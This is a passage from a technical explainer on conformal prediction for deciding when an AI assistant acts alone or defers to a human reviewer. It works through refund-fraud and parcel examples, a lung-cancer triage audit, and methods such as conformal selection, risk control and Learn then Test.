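This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) used it in a workshop poster, *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents. Each score combines benchmark results, adoption, online sentiment and the health of the agent's software project. The intervals are for an agent's score 24 hours ahead, not for whether its answers are right, and their target coverage was 80 percent.

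With one threshold for all agents, coverage averaged 64.6 percent for the 15 "volatile" agents, the ones on which online platforms disagreed most. Gao and colleagues then calibrated the volatile and stable agents separately. Coverage for the volatile group rose to 80.4 percent, and its intervals widened by 22 percent on average. Coverage for the 35 stable agents stayed at 80 percent.

The size of the original gap is uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. If the stable agents averaged 80 percent coverage and the volatile ones 64.6, the average over all 50 would be about 75 percent, but the poster gives 80.4. It also counts five volatile agents below 75 percent coverage in one place and 11 in another. Theory does predict lower coverage for the volatile agents when they share a threshold with agents that have smaller errors.

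Grouping by the right answer works too, even though the right answer to a new case is unknown. The procedure computes a separate threshold from each class's calibration cases and tests each candidate answer against the threshold for its class. Zwart calibrates this way throughout. This method would have exposed the useless fraud model from the previous section, which gave every request the same probabilities and, with a single threshold, approved every fraud. Honest calibration cases all score 0.05 and fraudulent ones all score 0.95, so these become the two thresholds. Every new request meets both, so every set contains both labels and the gate sends every request to a reviewer.

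When the model does have some information, the retailer has to trade one class against the other. Zwart shows that with two classes, the threshold for one class determines which cases get a set containing only the other. If the retailer raises the threshold for "fraudulent" to catch more fraud, some sets that contained only "honest" now contain both labels, and more honest customers wait for a reviewer.

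The retailer must choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores, or the scores within a group will no longer be exchangeable with the new score. The requests the assistant acts on also form a group, but the threshold helps determine which requests belong to it, so separate calibration does not directly give a guarantee for them.

### How small can a group be?

Each group has to supply its own calibration cases. As before, a finite threshold exists only if position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ lies within the list of scores, but n now counts only the cases in the group. This requires

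n ≥ 1/α − 1,

so a group with ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 cases or fewer has none. At α = 0.10 that means eight cases or fewer, at α = 0.05 it means 18, and at α = 0.01 it means 98. If only five of the retailer's 99 calibration requests were fraudulent, a 90 percent threshold for fraud would not exist. Every set would then include "fraudulent", and the assistant could never approve a refund by itself.

The minimum is enough for the guarantee to hold on average, but each group's coverage follows the Beta law, with n equal to the number of calibration cases in that group. With nine cases, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, and the group's coverage has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points and falls below 80 percent in 13 percent of calibration draws. Splitting a calibration set into finer groups therefore evens out coverage between groups but makes each group's coverage less certain. With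 100 cases in a group, the standard deviation is 3 points, so a retailer with 1,000 calibration cases could have about ten equally large groups at that precision.

Overlapping groups use up the data even faster. A parcel can be foreign, heavy, fragile and sent in December, all at once. Ten such yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations. Giving each combination its own finite threshold at α = 0.10 would take at least 9,216 calibration cases, even if they were spread evenly.

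### Thresholds that vary with the input

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès showed how to handle overlapping groups without dividing the data into cells. They made the threshold a function of the input, for example a base value plus one amount if the parcel is foreign and another if it is heavy. With ten such properties, the method estimates eleven numbers instead of 1,024 thresholds.

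The numbers come from quantile regression, which fits a function so that a chosen share of the data lies below it. The regression minimizes a total penalty, to which each calibration case adds 1 − α for every unit its score is above the threshold, or α for every unit it is below. Slightly raising the amount added for foreign parcels reduces the penalty by 1 − α per unit for each foreign score above the threshold and increases it by α per unit for each one below. At the best fit these changes balance, so a share α of the foreign scores lies above the threshold, apart from a few cases exactly on it. The same holds for heavy parcels and every other group with its own term, even if the groups overlap.

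The resulting guarantee is for weighted averages. Let f be a weight that is never negative and that can be written as a combination of the terms in the threshold function. Then

E[ f(X) · 1{Y ∈ C(X)} ] / E[ f(X) ] ≥ 1 − α,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 for foreign parcels and 0 for the rest, this is coverage among foreign parcels. If the threshold function includes a term that is largest at 2.3 kg and fades with distance, the guarantee covers an average over parcels of roughly that weight. It does not cover any exact weight, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

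Gibbs, Cherian and Candès include the new case in the regression, trying each possible score for it, and their guarantee still averages over calibration draws. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) studies the simpler procedure of fitting the regression once on the held-out data. It shows that ordinary split conformal prediction has, with high probability, close to the desired coverage for the calibration set actually drawn, and that the single quantile regression is also sound for coverage within groups. The retailer faces both problems, since it wants its one deployed rule to work for each of the groups it cares about.

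If the regression has too many terms for the amount of data, it overfits the calibration scores, and coverage on new cases drifts away from the target. Separate guarantees for foreign parcels and heavy parcels also do not guarantee coverage for heavy foreign parcels. If these are a small part of each group, their coverage could be poor while both group averages stay at 90 percent. The retailer would have to add a term for the combination to get a guarantee for them.

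### The case at hand

These methods partly address Recht's criticism, but none of them gives the customer a probability for a single request. Hullman reports Recht's charge that conformal guarantees mislead by mixing up how often the procedure is right with how likely a particular prediction is to be right. But the probability in the theorem clearly refers to the procedure, not to a particular prediction. Shafer and Vovk make the same distinction in their remark about withdrawing a bet after seeing the set.

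People who use the theorem do confuse its average guarantee with a guarantee for a single case. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Hullman cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction for "personalized measures of uncertainty". The sets do depend on the individual patient's data, which probably explains the mistake, but the guarantee is not about that patient. She also lists the opposite mistake: some sceptical papers dismiss conformal prediction because its coverage is only marginal, overlooking the group and class versions. In her earlier reply, she thought Recht had overlooked them too.

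Recht also objected that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about whether the sets are useful, since one can have 95 percent coverage with only two data points. The guarantee does hold with two calibration cases, but that is below the minimum sample size for a finite threshold at α = 0.05, so every set contains every answer.

Hullman accepts these limitations but doubts that they settle whether the sets are useful. Confidence intervals have much the same problem, because their guarantee describes the method but users want a statement about the interval they have. She would compare prediction sets with whatever people would use instead. A doctor might otherwise see only the model's top diagnosis, or a fixed-length list with the model's unreliable probabilities attached. A conformal set at least grows when the model is less certain, and it could remind a hurried doctor of a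 condition worth checking, though it could also distract with irrelevant ones. Researchers who commented on her post had run a preregistered randomised trial of this comparison, in which people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee.

For systems that act without a person, Hullman finds it hard to argue that conformal sets are no better than ignoring uncertainty, but that is a weak standard for a gate. The retailer could instead choose a cutoff for the model's probability by checking it on held-out cases. Cherian's calculation shows that with a few hundred cases, this would give nearly the same threshold as the conformal formula. The conformal method's advantage over such a cutoff is less the exact 90 percent coverage than knowing how far coverage can stray and being able to control it by group.

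Finally, Recht argues that people can often correct a bad decision later, so a single best guess followed by corrections may be nearly as good as a careful statement of uncertainty. Hullman disagrees, and one of her commenters added that after a wrong diagnosis the remaining treatments are usually worse than those available at the start. For the retailer, whether a mistake can be corrected depends on the action. If the assistant wrongly declines a refund, the customer can complain and a reviewer can pay it, but if the assistant pays a fraudster, the money is probably gone. Knowing that the sets were right for 90 percent of all requests would not help the retailer much in that case.

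## How often is the system wrong on the cases where it acts?

A set can miss the right answer without leading to a wrong action, as the empty set for the gift voucher did. The error rate among actions is the share of singletons that miss the right answer.

### Two possible answers

If there are only two possible answers, such as "honest" and "fraudulent", an empty set always misses and a set with both answers never does. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use this to derive the error rate among singletons. If the sets miss exactly a share α of the right answers, then

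α = P(empty) · 1 + P(singleton) · P(wrong | singleton) + P(both) · 0,

which rearranges to

P(wrong | singleton) = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

Two gates with 90 percent coverage (α = 0.10) can have different error rates when the assistant acts. The first gate returns a singleton for 40 percent of requests and both answers for the rest. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so every miss is a singleton, and 0.10/0.40, or 25 percent, of the assistant's actions are wrong. The second gate returns singletons for 96 percent of requests and empty sets for 4 percent. Every empty set is a miss but leads to no action, so the error rate among actions is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.96, or 6.25 percent.

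The overall miss rate α is an average over the singletons and the deferred sets, so if the deferred sets miss less often than α, the singletons must miss more often. With two answers and the score 1 − p(y | x), the deferred sets either all contain both answers or are all empty, because, as Zwart shows, thresholds that allow sets with both answers rule out empty ones. With a single threshold of 0.5 or more, the gate defers only sets with both answers, which never miss, so the error rate among actions is higher than α. If the threshold is below 0.5, the gate defers only empty sets, which always miss, so the error rate is lower than α.

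The threshold falls below 0.5 only if the model favoured the right answer in about 90 percent of the calibration cases (for the retailer, at least 90 of the 99). So at α = 0.10, a system with this kind of gate is wrong on fewer than 10 percent of the cases where it acts only if the model would have been wrong on less than about 10 percent of all cases without the gate.

The formula assumes that the miss rate is exactly α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for an online version of conformal prediction, which learns the right answer to each case before predicting the next and settles ties at random. Split conformal prediction calibrates only once, so the deployed rule's coverage can be a few percentage points off target. If the retailer's calibration set gave 87 percent coverage instead of 90, with 40 percent singletons and no empty sets, 0.13/0.40 or 32.5 percent of actions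 would be wrong, instead of 25 percent. The error rate rises by 7.5 points because the 3-point shortfall in coverage is divided by the share of singletons.

To allow for this, they run the split version at a stricter level,

α̃ = α − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 500 cases, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, this is 0.052. Coverage is then at least 1 − α with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and whenever it is, the error rate among singletons is at most (α − P(empty))/P(singleton). Their printed formula has α̃ in the numerator, but the argument only supports α, which gives a weaker bound.

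The shares of empty sets and singletons can be counted without knowing any right answers. Among n new cases with e empty sets and s singletons, the estimated error rate among actions is

(nα − e) / s.

For example, if 1,000 new requests give 700 singletons and no empty sets, the estimate is 100/700, or 14.3 percent. The retailer could compute this before any reviewer looks at a file. But the estimate assumes that coverage holds, so it can look acceptable even after coverage has failed. It is also noisy when α is large, because there are many empty sets and few singletons.

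The same calculation works for groups the retailer can recognise from the input, such as foreign customers, if each group has its own threshold. It doesn't work for groups defined by the right answer, such as fraudulent requests, because the retailer can count its empty sets but can't tell how many of them belong to such a group.

The retailer can't always get the combination of errors and deferrals it wants by changing α. As α rises, sets with both answers shrink to singletons and singletons shrink to empty sets, so the share of singletons can first rise and then fall. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues varied α using a simple nearest-neighbour method on a dataset about whether chemicals biodegrade. At most about 40 percent of the sets were singletons at any value of α, so the gate had to defer at least about 60 percent of cases. Two values of α could also give the same share of singletons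 but different error rates, in which case the smaller α is better.

### More than two answers

The refund assistant chooses between three answers, so a set with two of them can also miss. The formula then becomes an upper bound. A wrong singleton is still always a miss, and misses make up at most a share α of all cases, so

P(wrong | singleton) ≤ α / P(singleton).

If 60 percent of the retailer's sets are singletons, at most 16.7 percent of the assistant's actions are wrong. At 25 percent, the bound is 40 percent, and at 10 percent or less, every action could be wrong. Subtracting the share of empty sets from α tightens the bound. The true error rate may be much lower, because some misses can be sets with two answers.

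Raising the share of singletons at the same α lowers the bound, but the actual error rate can go up. Removing an answer from a two-answer set may turn a correct deferral into a wrong action, and marginal coverage does not limit how often this happens. The score in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* sometimes raised the share of singletons by more than 20 percent compared with standard scores, and empty sets were very rare in its experiments.

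### The cases a rule picks out

Singletons are one example of a problem that statisticians call selective inference. A guarantee that holds on average over all cases may not hold for the cases that a rule selects.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a curve of predictions surrounded by a prediction band. The band contains the outcome often enough overall, but it misses far more often where the prediction exceeds a cutoff than elsewhere. A company uses such a cutoff when it follows up only the drug candidates that its model expects to be highly effective.

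A drug candidate can have a high predicted effect because it works well or because the model has overestimated it, so choosing the highest predictions tends to select overestimates. Something similar can happen when a gate selects singletons, since it acts whether a request got a single answer because it is easy or because the model is confidently wrong. In the two-answer example with 25 percent wrong actions, the singletons contained every miss because the deferred sets were never wrong.

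Selection can also raise coverage. If the parcel assistant in the earlier example had promised delivery dates only for domestic parcels, its coverage on those parcels would have been higher than average. The retailer cannot determine from marginal coverage alone whether its own rule will raise or lower coverage.

### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the retailer screens 1,000 refund requests for fraud, of which 80 are fraudulent. The assistant approves a refund by itself if the prediction set contains only "honest" and sends every other request to a reviewer. The table gives invented counts for each kind of set, following Zwart's method for auditing a gate.

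| Prediction set | Honest requests | Fraudulent requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "honest" | 650 | 50 | the assistant approves |
| Only "fraudulent" | 50 | 10 | a reviewer decides |
| Both | 220 | 20 | a reviewer decides |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | a reviewer decides |

The prediction sets leave out the right answer for 50 honest and 50 fraudulent requests, so coverage is 90 percent. The same counts give four different rates.

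| Rate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage | sets without the right answer / all cases | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Wrong actions among all cases | wrong approvals / all cases | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| Wrong actions among actions | wrong approvals / all approvals | 50/700 = 7.1% |
| Harmful cases let through among harmful cases | wrong approvals / all fraudulent requests | 50/80 = 62.5% |

Someone who heard only the first three figures might think the gate was working reasonably well. It lets through five of every eight frauds.

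The purpose of the gate determines which rate to control. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) distinguish two risks. Marginal deployment risk is the expected harm from actions averaged over all cases, and selective deployment risk is the average harm per action. Harm can be 0 or 1, as in the table, or any amount in between, such as the money lost on a wrong refund.

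Limiting the marginal deployment risk works when the retailer has a fixed budget for errors. If it can accept 20 wrong approvals per 1,000 requests, it can set the limit at 2 percent. But the assistant could then approve just 50 of them and get 20 wrong, an error rate of 40 percent among approvals. If each approval has to be trustworthy, the retailer needs to limit the selective risk, which for a large batch of cases is close to the error rate among actions.

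The word "coverage" adds to the confusion, because in research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, it usually means the share of cases the model answers. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares both approaches on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants, at α = 0.10. The conformal sets contained the right answer for 90.4 percent of requests and had 1.67 answers on average. The selective method had "94.0% coverage", with one answer per request and a guaranteed risk of at most 6.3 percent. That risk is the share of all requests, including declined ones, that the model answers wrongly. Among answered requests the limit is 6.3/94.0, or 6.7 percent, which is only slightly higher because the model answers nearly all requests. If it answered only 20 percent of them, the same guarantee would allow almost a third of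 its answers to be wrong.

Good coverage in each class doesn't determine the error rate on the cases where the system acts either. Zwart reports results for one of the Tox21 toxicity tests, in which about 15 percent of the chemicals were toxic. He used a separate threshold for each class, and the sets missed the right label for about 8 percent of the non-toxic chemicals and 7 percent of the toxic ones. Singletons made up 76.8 percent of all sets, and 10.5 percent of the singletons were wrong.

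We can also work out the error rate for each label from his figures. "Not toxic" singletons were wrong about 2 percent of the time, but "toxic" singletons were wrong about 40 percent of the time, so a laboratory that threw out every chemical with a "toxic" singleton would be throwing out a non-toxic chemical in about two cases out of five. The rate is this high because non-toxic chemicals were nearly six times as common as toxic ones, so the small share of them that the gate labelled toxic made up a large part of all the "toxic" singletons.

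### Rare classes

Marginal coverage does say something about how many harmful cases a gate can let through, but for rare harms it says very little. The worst case is again that every miss falls in one group. If the harmful class makes up a share π of all cases, the gate misses at most a share α/π of it, so

coverage of the harmful class ≥ 1 − α/π,

or zero if α is larger than π. With α = 0.10, a class that makes up half of all cases has coverage of at least 80 percent. If the class makes up 22.8 percent of cases, the floor falls to 56 percent. At 10 percent or below there is no floor at all, so a gate with 90 percent coverage could miss every fraud in the retailer's example.

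Empty sets go to a reviewer, so the share of harmful cases let through can be smaller than the share missed.

### An audit of lung-cancer triage

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates on records of patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. Li and colleagues applied two existing models that predict whether a patient will die within 24 months, one from clinical information and the other from features of medical images. If the prediction set contained only "survives", the rule released the patient without review. If it contained only "dies", the rule flagged the patient for urgent attention. It deferred all other patients to ordinary review. Li and colleagues counted both flagged and deferred patients as human review, because both take up clinicians' time. The audit was retrospective, so the rule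 was not used to decide any patient's care.

The models were trained on 420 patients, 59.8 percent of whom died within 24 months. In the new group, 28 of 123 patients (22.8 percent) died. A model trained on patients with a high death rate may overestimate the risk of death in a group with a lower rate, so Li and colleagues also tested a correction. It shifts every patient's predicted log-odds of death by the same amount, chosen so that the average prediction matches the death rate in a sample of the new group.

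They divided the 123 patients at random into 31 for fitting the correction, 31 for calibration and 61 for evaluation, and repeated this 200 times. In each split, no patient's outcome was used both to set the rule and to evaluate it. The score was 1 minus the predicted probability of the true outcome. They set α = 0.10 and used one threshold for all patients. The table gives the averages for the clinical model.

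| Clinical model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent to human review | 100% | 42.5% |
| Marginal coverage | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| Coverage among patients who died | 100% | 61.0% |
| Patients who died and were released, among all who died | 0% | 39.0% |

The rule would have released 39 percent of the patients who went on to die, and in the worst 5 percent of splits it released at least 77 percent of them. A hospital that looked only at the first two rows would miss this, because those rows show only that the workload fell by more than half while coverage stayed almost the same.

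The total number of misses barely changed after the correction, but the misses shifted from survivors to patients who died. Before the correction, every miss was a survivor, whom the rule sent to review anyway. After it, patients who died and whom the rule had released made up 8.9 percent of all patients (0.390 × 0.228), which is nearly all of the 9.0 percent miscoverage.

This can happen because the same threshold applies to both classes. A survivor's score is the predicted probability of death, and the score of a patient who died is 1 minus that probability. Lowering every prediction therefore lowers survivors' scores and raises the scores of patients who died. The highest tenth of scores, which the threshold cuts off, then consists mostly of patients who died despite a low predicted risk. Coverage among patients who died was 61 percent, not far above the floor of 56 percent.

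The error rate among released patients makes the system look much better than the share of deaths released does. On average, 14.8 percent of the released patients died, compared with 22.8 percent of the whole group. The model did better than chance, since releasing 57.5 percent of patients at random would have released 57.5 percent of the deaths. But neither model distinguished well between patients who died and patients who survived. A patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived 69 percent of the time with the clinical model and 62 percent with the imaging model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

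The imaging model gave almost identical results with and without the correction. The human review rate was 47.8 percent in both cases, and the rule released about 41 percent of the patients who died. Li and colleagues treat this model as a check that the correction does not always increase such releases. Even without the correction, a single threshold and a weak model were enough to cause these releases.

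With a separate threshold for each class, the clinical model released only 1.7 percent of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6 percent of all patients to review, mainly because the calibration data included too few deaths. A finite threshold for the "dies" class at α = 0.10 requires at least nine deaths, and the 31 calibration patients included seven on average. In 77 percent of splits there were fewer than nine, so every prediction set included "dies" and the rule could not release anyone.

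Li and colleagues conclude that the number of deaths, rather than the choice of threshold, limits the method. When they used 61 patients for calibration, only 1 percent of splits had too few deaths, but the rule still sent 85 percent of patients to review and released 6.6 percent of those who died. The small number of deaths still explains some of this, because with fewer than 19 deaths the threshold is the highest score among them. The weak model probably explains much of the rest. With more deaths for calibration, the rule could release closer to 10 percent of the patients who died, but how many survivors it could release would depend on how well the model tells the two groups apart.

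Changing α did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.30, and at every value the clinical model with the correction required less review but had more released deaths.

Li and colleagues caution that the audit covers one group of patients. The 200 splits reuse the same 123 people, so they show how much the results depend on the split and are not 200 independent tests. Li and colleagues excluded 67 of the original 211 patients for incomplete data and another 21 because their follow-up ended before 24 months without a recorded death, so the results may not hold for the full group. The correction also needs outcomes that take two years to arrive, so a new hospital could not use it as a quick adjustment. They describe the work as an audit of a mechanism and say it neither validates the models clinically nor supports releasing patients unattended.

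The 39 percent figure could therefore be quite different in another hospital. The floor depends only on α and the death rate. At 90 percent coverage and a death rate of 22.8 percent, marginal coverage alone would allow a rule to release up to 44 percent of the patients who go on to die.

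## Which methods give a guarantee for the action taken?

Ordinary calibration gives a guarantee that is averaged over all cases, so it may not hold for the ones the system acts on. Statisticians have tried to fix this by recalculating the threshold from cases the gate would have picked, accepting answers in batches with a limit on the share of bad ones, tuning the gate directly to an error rate, and building the payoffs of the actions into the prediction sets.

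### Recalibrating on the cases the rule would have picked

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, aim for selection-conditional coverage, which is coverage among only those cases that a rule has picked out:

P( Y ∈ C(X) | the rule selects X ) ≥ 1 − α.

The refund assistant's rule selects a request if its prediction set is a singleton under the threshold of 0.60. The retailer cannot quite get the guarantee by computing a new threshold from the calibration requests that also have singletons, because the new request and the calibration requests are no longer exchangeable after selection. Each calibration request helped to set the threshold of 0.60 that decides whether it counts as selected, but the new request did not.

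Jin and Ren restore the balance by swapping. For a selected new request and a candidate answer y, their method works as follows.

1. Assume that y is the right answer to the new request, and put the new request into the calibration set in place of calibration request i.
2. Treat request i as the new one and run the whole rule again, including the calculation of the first threshold.
3. If the rule selects request i, add it to a reference set. Do this for every calibration request.
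4. Compute a second threshold from the scores in the reference set with the usual formula, and keep y if its score is at or below it.

Suppose that 60 of the retailer's 99 calibration requests end up in the reference set, whichever answer it tries. The single answer was right for 52 of them and wrong for 8, or 13.3 percent. At α = 0.10, the second threshold is the 55th smallest score, since ⌈61 × 0.90⌉ = 55. The right answer's score is at most 0.60 for the 52 requests whose sets contained it and higher for the 8 whose sets left it out, so the 55th smallest score is the third smallest of those 8. If that score is 0.68, the new sets contain every answer with a probability of at least 0.32.

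The request about the broken kettle, with a probability of 0.85 for approval, still has a single answer in its set. The request with probabilities of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, which the assistant used to approve, now has both "approve" and "decline" in its set and goes to a reviewer.

But if the assistant acts only on the sets that are still singletons, it makes a second selection, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose the sets for a third of the selected requests gain a second answer, and those requests go to a reviewer. By the bound from the previous section, up to 0.10/(2/3), or 15 percent, of the remaining actions can be wrong.

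The method fits better when the system acts on every selected case and the set is part of the action. For example, the parcel assistant could promise a delivery window for the ten parcels with the longest forecasts each day. For such a rule, Jin and Ren show that the reference set consists of the calibration parcels with longer forecasts than every parcel outside the top ten. If these are all foreign parcels, the window is about plus or minus 4.93 days instead of 3.85, and 90 percent of the selected parcels arrive within it.

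The proof requires that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, given the inputs of any other new cases, and that the rule does not depend on the order of the calibration cases. Any rule that meets this condition is allowed, including a budget optimisation. In Jin and Ren's tests on drug discovery and health risks, ordinary sets covered the selected cases too rarely or too often, while the recalibrated sets met the target coverage.

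The method leaves less calibration data to work with, because it uses only the calibration requests in the reference set. If that set has fewer than nine requests, there is no finite threshold at α = 0.10. The method also takes extra computing time. With three possible answers and 99 calibration requests, the retailer has to rerun its rule up to 297 times for each new request, although shortcuts exist for many common rules.

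### Accepting answers in batches

Jin and Candès (2022) show in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* that ordinary prediction sets can be a poor filter. In a collection of molecules of which 3 percent were active against an HIV target, they picked every molecule whose set contained only "active". Coverage was almost exactly on target, but about 80 percent of the picks were inactive at 90 percent coverage, and more than 35 percent were inactive at 99 percent. At the 90 percent level, about nine sets in ten contained both labels and none was empty, so every set that missed the true label was among the remaining tenth, which contained only one label.

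Their alternative, conformal selection, tests whether each case is good enough to accept and limits the expected share of bad cases among those it accepts. It does not use prediction sets. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) applies this method to answers that language and vision models have already written, to decide whether to use each one.

For the refund assistant, the retailer tests the most probable answer and counts it as bad if a reviewer would have decided differently. The retailer also needs a trust score that predicts whether an answer is good, which can come from a small second model trained on labelled requests outside the calibration set. The procedure then takes three steps.

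1. Give each new request a p-value: p = (1 + b) / (n + 1), where b is the number of calibration requests that had a bad answer and a trust score at least as high as the new one's.
2. Sort the p-values of the m new requests from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. Accept the k requests with the smallest p-values and defer the rest.

The last two steps are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. Suppose ten requests have come in, the retailer has 99 calibration requests, and α = 0.10. The limits αk/m are then 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

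| Request, by p-value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The sixth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the assistant acts on six answers and sends the other four requests to a reviewer. A p-value of 0.06 means that about 6 percent of all requests have both a bad answer and a level of trust at least as high as the sixth request's, so we would expect 0.6 such requests among ten. Six requests reach that level of trust, so the estimated share of bad answers among them is 0.6/6, or 10 percent, which is the limit the retailer chose.

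The resulting guarantee is

E[ bad answers accepted / max(answers accepted, 1) ] ≤ α.

Statisticians call the left-hand side the false discovery rate. The guarantee requires that each new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, given the other new cases, and that no two trust scores tie, which adding a little random noise can ensure. A poor trust score doesn't break the guarantee, but the assistant will accept few answers. With plenty of data, the procedure's cutoff is the lowest trust score for which a share α of the answers above it are bad. A trust score that separates good answers from bad ones lowers that cutoff.

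The expectation is over batches, and a batch in which the assistant accepts nothing counts as zero. An assistant whose answers are all wrong could therefore meet the 10 percent limit by accepting nothing in nine batches out of ten. The weakness is greatest when requests arrive one at a time (m = 1). The rule then accepts whenever p ≤ α, and the limit applies only to the marginal deployment risk from the previous section, which here is the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong. Jin and Ren make the same point about the false coverage rate, a related measure for prediction sets. When there is only one new case, any ordinary conformal set already controls it.

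Large batches need more calibration data. With 99 calibration requests, no p-value can be below 0.01, so in a batch of 1,000 the assistant accepts either at least 100 requests or none.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on two question-answering datasets with two older open models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, selecting from 500 questions at a time. They counted an answer as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The guarantee covers only this criterion, so the share of false answers among those accepted could exceed α. For example, an answer that shares many words with the reference but gets a date wrong would count as good.

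Conformal selection also limits only one of the error rates that might matter for a gate. Jin and Candès suggest using it in health care to control the share of high-risk patients among those the model filters out as low-risk. In the lung-cancer audit, that would have limited the share of released patients who died (14.8 percent), but not directly the share of dying patients whom the rule released (39 percent).

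### Tuning the gate to a chosen risk

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues developed three methods for controlling errors other than missed answers. Each starts with an adjustable gate and a loss, which is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome of a case is. The methods differ in what they assume about the loss and how strong their guarantees are.

Suppose the refund assistant acts whenever its highest probability reaches a cutoff, and the retailer has 1,000 labelled requests for calibration. The retailer fixed four cutoffs in advance, and the table gives invented results for each.

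| Cutoff | Actions | Wrong actions | Wrong actions among all requests | Wrong actions among actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 800 | 80 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 42 | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 15 | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.97 | 100 | 12 | 1.2% | 12.0% |

Raising the cutoff turns wrong actions into deferrals and never creates new ones, so the share of wrong actions among all requests is monotone, meaning it never increases as the cutoff rises. The error rate among actions can increase, because a higher cutoff also removes correct actions from the denominator. Here it falls to 5 percent and then rises to 12 percent. This could happen if fraudsters have learned to write requests that look perfect, so that an unusual number of the most confident approvals are wrong.

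**Conformal risk control** handles monotone risks. For a loss that is 1 for a wrong action and 0 otherwise, it picks the most permissive cutoff for which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where W is the number of wrong actions among the n calibration cases. If the retailer can accept wrong actions on 2 percent of all requests, the method picks 0.90, since 16/1,001 is 1.6 percent, while 0.70 would give 4.3 percent. The expected loss on a new request is then at most α. The proof needs exchangeable cases, and each case's loss must never rise as the gate tightens. If the loss is 1 when a set misses the right answer, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

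**Risk-controlling prediction sets** also need a monotone risk, but their guarantee applies to the gate the retailer deploys. The method computes an upper confidence limit for the risk at each cutoff, then picks the most permissive cutoff for which the limit is below α there and at every stricter cutoff. The risk of the chosen gate is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets. At δ = 0.10, the upper limit is about 2.1 percent for a cutoff of 0.90 and 1.8 percent for 0.97, so a retailer with a 2 percent budget would have to move to 0.97.

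That choice reduces wrong actions per request but raises the error rate among actions from 5 to 12 percent in the calibration data.

Neither method can simply switch to the error rate among actions, because that rate is a ratio of two averages. The retailer can rewrite the requirement that the rate be at most α as an average over all requests:

E[ 1{act} · ( 1{wrong} − α ) ] ≤ 0.

The term 1{act} is 1 if the assistant acts, and 1{wrong} is 1 if its answer is wrong; both are 0 otherwise. Deferring a wrong action now lowers a request's contribution from 1 − α to 0, while deferring a correct one raises it from −α to 0. We can therefore no longer find one safe cutoff and assume that all stricter ones are safe.

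**Learn then Test** does not need a monotone risk, because it tests every cutoff separately. The retailer can apply it to the error rate among actions as follows.

1. Fix a list of cutoffs before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each cutoff, take the calibration requests on which the gate acts. Compute the probability of seeing so few wrong actions, or fewer, if the true error rate were exactly α. This is a binomial probability and serves as the p-value.
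3. Divide δ by the number of cutoffs, and certify each cutoff whose p-value is at or below the result.
4. Deploy any certified cutoff, for example the one at which the assistant acts most often.

With α = δ = 0.10 and four cutoffs, a cutoff's p-value must be at most 0.025 for the retailer to certify it. The p-values are about 0.53 for the cutoff of 0.50, 0.007 for 0.70, 0.001 for 0.90, and 0.80 for 0.97. The retailer can certify 0.70 and 0.90, and would choose 0.70 because the assistant then handles 60 percent of requests by itself. With a probability of at least 90 percent over calibration sets, the error rate among the assistant's actions is at most 10 percent.

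This guarantee applies to the deployed rule and to the cases on which it acts, which is close to what the retailer wanted. It requires the calibration cases to be independent draws from one source, because exchangeability is not enough for the binomial calculation. The method may also fail to certify any cutoff. In this example, a cutoff needs at least 36 actions among the calibration cases even if none of them are errors, and an error limit of 1 percent would raise that minimum to 368.

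Testing cutoffs in a fixed order can save data. The retailer starts with the cutoff it expects to be safest, tests each in turn at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. But this relies on a good guess about the order. If the retailer assumed that the strictest cutoff was safest and started with 0.97, it would fail the first test and certify nothing.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

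So far, every wrong action has counted the same. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start from a payoff u(a, y) for taking action a when the truth is y. They study a cautious decision-maker who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff. For each input x the system chooses an action a(x) and states a minimum ν(x), subject to

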